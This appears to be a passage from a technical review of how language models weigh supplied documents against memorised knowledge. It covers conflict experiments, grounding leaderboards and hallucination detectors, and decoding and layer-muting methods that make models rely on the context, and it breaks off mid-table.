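A document can keep a model from giving its trained answer even without contradicting that answer. According to Jeripity Venkata, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested six models in three fields and found that supplied text led them to disregard the trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the text was relevant. For example, a model might name the director of *The Dark Knight* when asked directly, but fail to do so when first given a passage about medieval poetry.

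Xie and colleagues observed something similar with passages that a search had ranked highly but that were not about the subject of the question. ChatGPT had answered all of these questions firmly when given no documents. With one irrelevant passage, it repeated its earlier answer in only 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%. With three, the figures were 5.9% and 83.5%.

ChatGPT reacted as context-only grounding requires, since the passages did not contain the answer. Llama 2 7B also stopped answering from memory, but it gave an irrelevant answer in 92.4% of cases with one passage and almost never chose "uncertain". A model that stops using its memory therefore does not necessarily abstain. Joren and colleagues found that larger models often answered correctly when the passages did not contain enough information, so models do not reliably stop using memory either. The passages in that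 study were usually on the right topic, which may have prompted recall.

### How the document words its claim

Most conflict experiments state the false claim flatly, whereas real documents also contain claims that are hedged, attributed to a source or presupposed. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, giving 65,778 statements. They tested open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 1 to 30 billion weights. Sixteen models had enough knowledge of the facts to be worth analysing.

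After a statement such as "The capital of France is London", each model was asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. A reply counted as following the statement only if both answers agreed with it. This guards against models that tend to answer "no" to everything. Unlike the PopQA studies, Du and colleagues also dropped every fact that a model got wrong without the statement.

Averaged over the models, the most effective wordings included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to an authority, emotional appeals, suppositions ("Suppose London is…") and sentences phrased as if for a child. The least effective were counterfactual conditionals, reports of someone's belief, hedged claims and rhetorical questions. The test compared rankings, so it shows which wordings worked better across models but not by how much.

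Some of this behavior is ordinary reading comprehension. A model that answers "Paris" after reading "My brother believes the capital of France is London" has not contradicted the sentence, which reports only a belief. A model that answers "London" after reading "Suppose London is the capital" may just be accepting a premise for the sake of the question. The faithful answer to a belief report names the person who holds the belief, which a yes-or-no test can't record. This matters for documents such as witness statements, where dropping "according to the tenant" changes the claim.

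Larger Gemma and Llama models followed the false statements less, while the instruction-tuned Qwen models stayed fairly compliant at most sizes. Instruction tuning usually lowered compliance, but it raised Qwen3-8B's by 18.1 points. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the effect of post-training varied between models. It lowered the rate at which Qwen3 models gave the memorised answer by 12.7 points on average, but raised it by 20.9 points for the instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. Developers who switch models therefore can't assume that the new one will behave like the old one.

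The wording of the question can matter even more than the wording of the document. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced an ordinary question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of…", and this changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

### Python functions that no longer exist

Programming libraries change after a model's training cutoff, which is a practical reason for models to follow a supplied document over their training when writing code. A developer may paste in a note that a function no longer exists and expect the model to stop using it. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested this on three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, using invented changes to Python.

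The researchers first had each model solve a programming problem and listed the functions and operators it used. They then gave it the same problem again, stating that one of these had been removed from the language. If the new program still used the removed item, they counted it as following memory.

Even the 8-billion model still used the removed function in 82.6% of cases, and removed operators in 89.4%. When the statement also offered a replacement with a new name and identical behaviour, 52.2% of the model's programs used only the old function, 25.7% used only the new one, and 13.8% used both. The smallest model did worse, using the removed function in 94.9% of its programs.

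Most of the few programs that complied worked. When Bae and colleagues made the removed function raise an error and reran the tests, about four in five of the 8-billion-parameter model's compliant programs passed.

It is hard to tell how much of the failure is specific to code, because the models are small and older than those in the *Three Regimes* study, and the removal of a basic operator from Python is not very believable. Still, writing a program involves many choices, and a model can fall back on a familiar function at any of them, while a one-word answer involves only one choice.

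The same models also resisted a plain false sentence about a famous fact. When the sentence named the wrong city as a country's capital, the 8-billion-parameter model kept its trained answer in 99.1% of cases. For Olympic gold medallists, which it had presumably learned less well, it followed the false sentence 76.7% of the time. The result for capitals shows that models do not accept every short contradiction. It may partly reflect the model family, since Llama 4 Maverick was the most resistant to a lone false sentence in *Three Regimes*, and Du and colleagues found Llama 3 less compliant than Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of similar size.

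### From one sentence to a long document

The 100% compliance in *Three Regimes* shows that recent models can set aside a memorised answer under favourable conditions. The instruction was explicit, the false statement was the entire document, and its wording nearly matched the question's. With a 200-page contract, the instruction can be just as explicit, but the relevant statement is only a small part of the document and its wording doesn't closely match the question's.

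A long document may contradict the model's memory in one place and agree with it in another. For example, the main body of a contract might set the customary notice period, and an amendment near the end might change it. Xie and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving models one passage that supported the trained answer and one that contradicted it. GPT-4 had followed the passages more than 90% of the time when given two that both contradicted its memory. With one passage on each side, it gave its trained answer in 65.4% of cases. With two passages contradicting its memory and one supporting it, it still gave its trained answer in 50.3% of cases.

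The order of the passages also mattered, as Llama 2 7B gave its trained answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar tendency to give the original answer when only some of the supplied passages had been altered. Even when all of them had been altered, 2–15% memorisation remained. All these models are old, and none of the newer studies here repeats the test with mixed evidence under a strict instruction.

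A model may also change its answer when the evidence for it is scattered. Xie and colleagues took passages that ChatGPT had relied on and split them into separate facts, while leaving the opposing passage whole. ChatGPT then switched to the opposing answer in 38.2% of cases, although the facts had not changed.

The distance between the statement and the question has less predictable effects. Fouilhé and colleagues placed unrelated prose about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. For Pythia 2.8B, adding 128 tokens of this prose raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same amount lowered the probability of following the statement by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. Filler made of true statements about other countries' capitals made Pythia models of almost every size less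 likely to follow the false statement. The longest filler was 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, so these results give little evidence about how models handle a full report.

A model that answers all 100 questions in a test correctly could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true failure rate of almost 3%. If a long summary contained 50 claims that conflicted with the model's memory, each with an independent 3% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Most documents conflict with a model's memory far less often than that, but a user cannot know where the conflicts are.

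The documents in these conflict experiments also always contain an answer, so the experiments don't show whether a model that adopts every false statement would abstain if the answer were missing.

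## Checking whether an answer stays within the documents

In the conflict experiments, researchers can tell which source a model used because they planted the false answer themselves. A lawyer using an assistant has only the document and the answer to compare. Grounding checkers automate this comparison, and developers use them to screen answers before users see them and to rank models by how often their answers stray from a text.

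### Checking an answer claim by claim

A checker splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false independently, then searches the document for the passage most relevant to each claim, usually by comparing vectors, as a RAG retriever does. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, built a similar tool for people checking summaries by hand. When a person selected words in the summary, the tool highlighted the most similar sentences in the source. A search for identical words would have found little, because recent models paraphrase freely.

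Finally, a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent. Some checkers use an entailment model, a network trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Others use a judging model, a general language model instructed to compare each claim with the documents.

Suppose a letting agent's file contains this note: "Rent is due on the first of the month. The tenant must give two months' notice, in writing. The landlord holds a deposit of £1,200. The tenant reports that the boiler was broken when she moved in." An assistant summarises it as follows: "The tenant must give one month's notice in writing. The landlord holds a deposit of £1,200, which a government-approved scheme must protect. The boiler was broken when she moved in."

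| Claim | What the note has on it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant must give one month's notice | Two months' notice | Contradicted |
| The notice must be in writing | "in writing" | Supported |
| The landlord holds a deposit of £1,200 | The same sum | Supported |
| A government-approved scheme must protect the deposit | Nothing about a scheme | Absent |
| The boiler was broken when the tenant moved in | The tenant reports that it was | Absent |

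The claim about the scheme is probably true, since English law generally requires one, but it didn't come from the note. The error in the boiler claim is easier to miss because nearly all the claim's words are in the note, but the summary presents the tenant's report as fact. Bao and colleagues give a similar example of a harmful change, in which "The Earth was believed flat" becomes "The Earth was flat". A checker can make the same mistake if it drops such a qualifier when splitting up the answer.

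The developer still has to combine the five labels into one result. Under context-only grounding, a single failed claim is enough to reject the answer. A more lenient score is the share of supported claims, here two out of five. The strict rule is more likely to reject long answers because they contain more claims that could fail.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test in which Google applies the strict rule. Hired writers produced 1,719 requests, each with a document from the web and an instruction to use only that document. About half of the documents are medical or legal. The documents average 2,500 tokens, or a few pages, and run up to 32,000. The writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

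One request is to name the famous economists mentioned in a short text on economic systems, using headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. If the text contains little about economists, this format may lead a model to add material from memory.

The test first checks whether the answer does what the user asked, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user asking why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the report but useless, so it counts as a failure. Several judging models then check whether the answer's claims are supported, except those that need no support. The score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

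For version 2, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the requests but replaced the original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They published results for 15 models in December 2025, along with a separate test of closed-book answers to 2,104 difficult factual questions. The table gives scores on both tests for ten of these models.

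| Model | Grounding score, version 2 | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Newer models did not always score higher on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap larger than the margins of error, even though it knew far more without documents. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Knowing more facts also seems to have little to do with keeping to a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than a third of the closed-book questions correctly but came second on grounding, while o3 answered 57.1% of them correctly and came second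 to last.

An experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score, 83.6%, when the first version launched (Google DeepMind, 2024). Scores were lower in version 2, but the judges had also changed, so the drop does not show that models got worse. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 human-labelled answers. The precision, recall and accuracy they report imply that 252 of these answers were grounded and 68 were not. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its original instructions, approved 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. It agreed with the human labels 80.9% of the time, only slightly more than the 78.8% that a judge would have reached by approving every answer.

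The new judges catch more ungrounded answers but also wrongly reject more grounded ones. On the same set, GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers and rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and rejected 42.

Errors of this size make the scores hard to read as percentages of grounded answers. If g is the true share of a model's answers that are grounded, r the share of grounded answers that the judges approve, and f the share of ungrounded answers that they approve, the measured score is rg + f(1 − g). On the 320 labelled answers, the two judges average about 0.78 for r and 0.42 for f. A model whose answers were all grounded would therefore score about 78%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 90%.

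But o3 scored 36.2%, which is below that floor. Either many of its answers failed the first check, or the judges' error rates vary between models. The formula is therefore unsuitable for correcting individual scores, but it does show that a score of 70% doesn't mean 30% of the answers contained an invention.

A judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on a separate set of labelled answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro approved between 37% and 95% of the ungrounded answers, depending on the prompt. With the prompt that produced the 37% rate, it also rejected 21% of the grounded answers.

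Judging models also tend to favour their own output, so the test uses judges from more than one developer. The top four models in version 2 are GPT-5 and models from the Gemini family. That could reflect favouritism or real quality, though OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last despite the OpenAI judge. About half of the requests are private, to guard against models being trained on the test. Google DeepMind (2025) has given these to Kaggle, Google's site for data competitions, which also runs the tests.

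### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Summarising a text is a narrower task than answering questions about it, since the model only has to restate what is there. Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG, has ranked models on this task since 2023. The prompt instructs each model to summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the article, without inferring anything or using its internal knowledge. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

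A model can also reply that it cannot summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the error rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult articles. To prevent this, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95%.

In late 2025, Vectara replaced its set of 1,000 articles with one of more than 7,700, because the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex. One is a technical manual that explains which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up.

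Error rates rose, as Vectara had expected, and were higher for long and complex articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked outside the top 25 at 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason at length before answering, also had rates above 10%.

With so many articles, chance could shift Gemini 3 Pro's rate by less than one percentage point either way. The ban on inference may explain part of the gap. A reasoning model breaks the rules if its summary includes a consequence it worked out from the text, even a correct one. But these models also differ from Flash-Lite in size and training, so the ranking can't show that reasoning is the cause.

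GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to the top on FACTS Grounding, where many requests are for an explanation or a comparison. A developer choosing between models would therefore reach different conclusions from the two leaderboards. Vectara's test is closer to the task of writing strict summaries, while FACTS Grounding is closer to answering questions about a report.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and recommends both at the end of its announcement, so high error rates among well-known models are good advertising. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The rates depend on HHEM's judgement, and the best public evidence of how that judgement can fail comes from Vectara's own researchers.

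### Where detectors fail

Bao and several of the other FaithBench researchers work at Vectara. The team had ten models summarise each of a set of short passages. They kept the passages for which popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, so that people would not spend time on errors that any program can find. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported words in the summaries, and the final set contains 750 of them.

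Bao and colleagues scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries it flags and the share of acceptable ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. The best detector, RAGAS running on GPT-4o, scored 62.3%, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 scored 55.3%. These figures apply only to difficult cases, and the detectors would do better on an ordinary mix of summaries. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were of the more dangerous kind, in which the detector passed a harmful summary as fully consistent.

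Splitting each summary into claims helped. RAGAS and TruLens, two programs that do this, scored 5 to 10 points higher than GPT-4o did when it judged each summary as a whole. The advantage disappeared on individual sentences, where both programs scored about 50%. Bao and colleagues, who ran the test, counted any sentence the programs skipped as approved, which probably lowered those scores. Even so, a developer who wants to highlight the unsupported sentence for a user cannot assume that a checker that judges whole summaries well will find the right one.

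Human annotators also struggled to agree. When they worked alone, their agreement on some batches was no better than chance, but it rose substantially after they discussed their differences. They agreed well on which summaries were fine and which were harmful, but less well on borderline cases.

Bao and colleagues therefore labeled harmless additions separately. An addition is benign if the source doesn't support it but common knowledge or logic does, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. For example, a passage gives the price of "Tesla's Model S", and the summary adds that Tesla makes the car. An addition is unwanted if it contradicts the source, or if neither the source nor general knowledge supports it. In one case, a summary assigned a goldfish's weight to a koi because the passage described both fish in one sentence. A third label, questionable, covers changes such as rounding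 a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours".

The distinction affects how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made unwanted additions in 48.0% of its summaries, which tied it for third place among the ten models. Counting questionable and benign additions as well raised its rate to 82.7% and moved it down to seventh. Someone summarising the news for general readers might prefer it to a model that ranks higher on the second count, but someone summarising witness statements would not.

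Benign additions are also hard to distinguish from unwanted ones. The annotators gave different labels to two additions that most readers would consider obvious. They labelled it benign when a summary described *Finding Dory* as a film, though the passage mentioned only a director and a screenplay. They labelled it unwanted when a summary referred to cases of a "disease", though the passage reported confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries by February 22, 2020.

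Context-only grounding forbids all unsupported additions, even benign ones. Bao and colleagues count a summary as acceptable if its only additions are benign, so a detector that enforced the context-only rule perfectly would lose points in their test for flagging such a summary. Anyone buying a checker for a context-only system needs to find out whether it flags benign additions.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, Vectara's later attempt to improve hallucination detection. FaithJudge gives a judging model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. Vectara reports that this improves detection substantially, and now has a second leaderboard that uses FaithJudge for summaries, answers to questions and text written from data.

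### Legal research tools and citations that don't support the claim

In 2024, lawyers could use commercial tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested several of these tools that year in *Hallucination-Free?*, using more than 200 legal questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, though less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

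The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. A vendor's promise that every citation links to a real case could therefore be true even if an answer misstates what the court decided. The percentages are out of date because both the tools and the models behind them have changed.

Newer general-purpose models also have this problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with web search.

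HalluHard distinguishes citing a source that doesn't exist from citing a real source for something it doesn't contain. On its research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of the first error from 38.6% to 7% and of the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore real sources cited for claims they don't support, which a program that only checks whether links work would miss.

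HalluHard tests general assistants, which can answer from memory, so its hallucination rates are weak evidence of how often a tool restricted to a legal database would hallucinate.

### Claims that pass for the wrong reason

Even a perfect checker could not determine where a claim came from, because its only inputs are the answer and the document. A claim the model recalled from memory passes if the document also contains it.

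This affects FACTS Grounding because its documents come from the public web. One of them discusses how American courts have treated federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded. A model trained on legal texts may be able to state the ruling from memory, so its answer could pass without relying on the supplied document.

Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the documents in training, but give three reasons why the test is still useful. The requests themselves are new. The score measures whether answers are based only on the supplied text, which pretraining does not aim for. And all leading models have trained on large amounts of web data, so the comparison is fair.

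The first reason is sound, because people often ask new questions about old documents. The second describes what the test is meant to measure, but its judges cannot detect whether the model used pretraining knowledge. The third relies on the assumption that similar training leads to similar recall, but the closed-book scores of the 15 models range from 15.8% to 76.4%. Still, those scores don't correlate closely with the grounding scores, which suggests that recall isn't the main reason some models do well.

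For a single answer, it may not matter much whether a supported claim came from the document or from the model's memory. A user who wants to know what the document contains gets a correct reply either way. If the model's memory is wrong, the document will contradict the claim or lack it, and a good checker will catch that.

Memorisation matters more when a developer uses scores from these checks to predict how a model will behave on other documents. Suppose a model has memorised the standard wording of a common contract and passes every check on unmodified copies. A client then supplies a copy with a different liability limit. The earlier passes are weak evidence that the model will report the new limit, because it could have recalled the old one without reading the contract. Private, recently edited or counterfactual documents make a better test, and developers can also use counterfactual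 ones in training.

Citations have the same weakness. *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the cited document supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on that document. When a model answers from its weights and then attaches a document that fits, the paper calls this post-rationalisation. In its experiments with 2024 models, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Prompting a model to give citations does not protect against this problem.

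A developer can check for post-rationalisation by applying the deletion and editing tests for context-only grounding to the cited passage. Editing is more informative here, because a model that repeats a claim after the passage is deleted may still have used both the passage and its memory the first time. Each test needs at least one extra run per claim, so it suits an audit better than a check on every answer.

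## Altering the computation while the model answers

A grounding checker can only reject an answer that the model has already written. Some researchers intervene earlier, changing how the model computes each word so that it relies more on the document and less on its memory. Most of these methods depend on a rough separation inside the network between the parts that use the document and the parts that recall memorised facts.

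### Copying and recalling

Current language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector for each token and update it layer by layer. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, write one layer's update to a vector h as

h̃ = h + Attention(h), then h′ = h̃ + FeedForward(h̃).

Each layer adds two contributions to a running total. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score for every possible next token, then converts those scores into probabilities.

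Attention brings in information from earlier tokens through separate units called heads, some of which copy earlier text. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Kazakhstan is Nur-Sultan. The capital of Kazakhstan is". At the last "is", a copying head finds where the same words appeared before and passes on what followed them, which raises the score of "Nur-Sultan".

A feed-forward layer works on one token's vector at a time and has no access to the rest of the text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, describe it as a memory made of keys and values:

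FeedForward(x) = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j = σ(x · k_j).

Each neuron j has a key k_j and a value v_j, both learned in training. The more closely the vector x matches k_j, the larger the activation a_j, and the more of v_j the layer adds to the total. By the last "is", attention has combined information from "capital" and "Kazakhstan" into one vector. This vector activates neurons whose values raise the score of Astana.

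If the copying heads add 2 points to the score for "Nur-Sultan" and the feed-forward layers add 3 to the score for "Astana", the model answers "Astana", other things being equal. This is a simplification, because what later layers add also depends on what earlier ones have added.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, showed that a model can lose much of its ability to use a document while still recalling facts from memory. In four layers of Qwen3-8B, they took the "dark space", the 5% of directions in the model's vectors that have the least direct effect on the word scores, and shuffled that part of the vectors between tokens. They tested the model on NQ-Swap, the name-swapped version of Natural Questions from Longpre and colleagues. The share of questions on which the document's answer was more probable than the alternative fell from 88% to 22%.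 On yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities, asked without a document, the model still scored 93–99%, almost the same as before. In Llama-3.1-8B, the NQ-Swap figure fell less, from 83% to 65%.

The shuffling raised the probabilities of the remembered answer and an unrelated name by almost the same amount. A model that fails to use a document may therefore be guessing rather than recalling.

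### Subtracting the answer from memory

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, leaves the inside of the network alone and changes only the final scores. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the document and once without it. Both runs include the answer written so far. The adjusted score is

(1 + a) × (score with the document) − a × (score without it),

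where a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

This example uses the 2020 encyclopedia entry that gives Kazakhstan's capital as Nur-Sultan. The scores below are invented, and the two names are the only candidates.

| | Astana | Nur-Sultan | Probability of Nur-Sultan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| With the document | 2.0 | 1.6 | 40% |
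| Adjusted, a = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.7 | 85% |

The document lowers Astana's score by 1.0 and raises Nur-Sultan's by 1.1, but Astana stays ahead. At a = 1, the formula applies those changes a second time, which puts Nur-Sultan ahead. At a = 0.5, Nur-Sultan would reach 66%.

Shi and colleagues set a to 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised the share of answers that matched the document from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, but only from 73.0% to 77.1% for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B. Among OPT models, the gain on knowledge conflicts grew with model size.

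The method also removed some unsupported additions. With ordinary decoding, a one-sentence summary of a news story about an actor's death gave his name as "Pat Lally" and his age as 82, while the summary produced with CAD used "Actor Lally" and gave no age.

However, as Shi and colleagues note, CAD does nothing when the document has no effect on the scores. Suppose someone deletes the capital from the encyclopedia entry, and Astana scores 3.0 with and without the document. The adjusted score is then 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0, so the model still gives the remembered answer. This behavior is reasonable if the aim is to settle conflicts, but context-only grounding requires the model to abstain in this case.

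### When the document and memory agree

The same formula can weaken a correct answer that both sources support. Suppose a newer article names Astana as the capital and Almaty as the largest city. With the article, Astana scores 3.0 and Almaty 1.5. Without it, they score 3.0 and −0.5. Ordinary decoding gives Astana a probability of 82%. At a = 1, Astana stays at 3.0 but Almaty rises to 3.5, so Astana's probability falls to 38%. This happens because the formula increases the scores of tokens that already score higher with the document than without it. The article's mention of Almaty raised its score by two points, while Astana's score was already high without the article.

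*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), which tested Llama and Mistral models, reports a case in which CAD replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage named Michael Gambon. The answer was "Michael Gambon" without the passage and also with it under ordinary decoding, but CAD changed it to "Richard Harris", the actor who had died. The passage mentions the first Dumbledore actor, which may have raised Harris's score.

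The size of the problem depends on the test. On the original Natural Questions passages, CAD improved most of the models Shi and colleagues tried, though it lowered FLAN-T5 11B from 85.5% to 82.5%. *AdaCAD* (2024) used a stricter test, NQ-Synth, on which CAD reduced performance by about 24%. According to *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), the documents in NQ-Synth contain the model's own answer, so they never conflict with it.

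AdaCAD sets a, the strength of the correction, separately for each token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the probabilities with the document differ from those without it. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and a large value suggests a conflict and produces a stronger correction. The highest value of a in an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap, where the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, where they agree, so agreement weakens the correction but doesn't remove it. AdaCAD performed about as well as ordinary decoding on NQ-Synth and gained 11.2% over it on NQ-Swap.

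An earlier method, COIECD, switches between two modes instead. According to *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), COIECD detects a conflict from changes in entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the candidate tokens. In AdaCAD's comparison, COIECD trailed AdaCAD by 2.8% without a conflict and by 12% with one. The method proposed in the 2026 paper predicts conflicts for a whole sentence from the model's attention patterns and adjusts the correction to their severity.

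Tao and Agrawal add a rule that can switch the correction off completely. At each token, their method compares the two runs:

- If their probabilities are close and the run without the document has a clear favourite, the method takes its scores unchanged.
- Otherwise, if the run with the document has even a small lead for one token, the method uses that run.
- If neither condition holds, it falls back on a CAD-style formula.

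In tests on questions with helpful, redundant and misleading passages, this rule raised accuracy by 26 to 42 points when added to CAD, and by 7 to 14 points when added to AdaCAD. The method used the fallback formula for only 1–2% of tokens, so almost all of the benefit came from choosing between the two runs rather than from mixing them. On a sample of 100 NQ-Swap questions, the method scored 51%, compared with 52% for ordinary decoding with the document.

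This method suits an assistant that may use its own knowledge, but in a context-only system it can preserve answers that the supplied text doesn't support. In one example, the question was when the United States normalised relations with China, and the passage mentioned only a major announcement in 1978. Ordinary decoding and CAD both gave "1978", while the new method kept the date learned in training, January 1, 1979. That date is correct, and Tao and Agrawal count it as a success, but a context-only system should have declined to give it because it was not in the passage.

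*Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps the model's first answer if the passage supports it, and otherwise repairs it with contrastive decoding. This condition is closer to context-only grounding, because an answer from memory isn't kept just because the model is confident in it.

### Muting feed-forward layers

If feed-forward layers supply remembered facts, turning some of them off should make the model rely more on the document. ParamMute (NeurIPS 2025) does this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model.

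Huang and colleagues first built CoFaithfulQA, a set of questions on which the model's memory sometimes conflicts with an accurate document. They asked each question several times without a document and kept it only if at least half of the replies gave the same answer. Two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, then judged whether that answer contradicted the document. These conflicts come from the model's real mistakes, not from swapping a name in the document.

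Huang and colleagues measured what share of each layer's neurons had an activation above zero. In some middle and later layers, the share was higher for answers that contradicted the documents than for those that agreed with them. This correlation doesn't show that the layers cause the errors, so they also weakened the layers, which made the contradicting answers less probable.

The full method picks the eight layers with the largest difference and multiplies their activations by λ:

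FeedForward(x) = Σ_j λ a_j v_j.

The layer works normally at λ = 1. Huang and colleagues got their best results at λ = 0, which removes the layer's contribution. They then fine-tuned the resulting model to rely on supplied documents.

The table gives average scores for the questions with a conflict, over the six datasets in CoFaithfulQA.

| Version of the model | Gave the document's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
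|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Muting only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Muting and fine-tuning | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Muting alone achieved most of the improvement without training. After fine-tuning, however, muting added little. It lowered the rate of remembered answers by 0.8 percentage points and barely changed the rate of document answers. If the percentages are shares of answers, at least 24% of the full method's replies gave neither the remembered answer nor the document's.

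The choice of layers mattered. When Huang and colleagues muted randomly chosen feed-forward layers instead, the model gave the document's answer 67.7% of the time and the remembered one 7.2% of the time, which was worse than muting nothing. Muting attention rather than the feed-forward layers also gave weaker results, at 68.4% and 6.8%.

Huang and colleagues used CoFaithfulQA both to choose the layers and to test the method, so a second benchmark, ConFiQA, which uses counterfactual documents, is a more independent check. On its simplest questions, the unmodified model gave the document's answer only 26.2% of the time and the remembered answer 38.5% of the time. With ParamMute, these figures were 81.2% and 3.7%. Fine-tuning alone, with counterfactual documents among the training data, gave 82.0% and 5.6%. Muting therefore seems to help more with suppressing remembered answers than with reading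 the document.

Muting more layers doesn't always help. When Huang and colleagues muted ten layers instead of eight, answers came from the document far less often, presumably because those layers do more than store facts. The harm that suppression may do to comprehension is a broader objection to strict grounding.

### Steering along one direction

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it answers. Lou and colleagues looked for a vector that would shift a model between relying on its memory and relying on the document, across many kinds of conflict between the two.

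They ran each question twice, first alone ("What is the capital of France?") and then after a false statement ("The capital of France is Lyon"). For each version, they averaged the vectors for the last token of the prompt over many questions at every layer. They chose the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, excluding the last layer if its difference only reflected the finished answer. The steering vector v is the average for the question alone minus the average with the false statement. While the model processes a new prompt, the method replaces the vector h at that layer and token with h + αv. A positive α should make the model favour its memory, and a negative α the document.

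The table shows results for steering towards the document. RGB is a set of 100 questions with retrieved passages that support a false answer, and each score is the share of replies that followed the passages.

| Model | NQ-Swap, unsteered | NQ-Swap, steered | RGB, unsteered | RGB, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4% | 55.5% | 62% | 82% |
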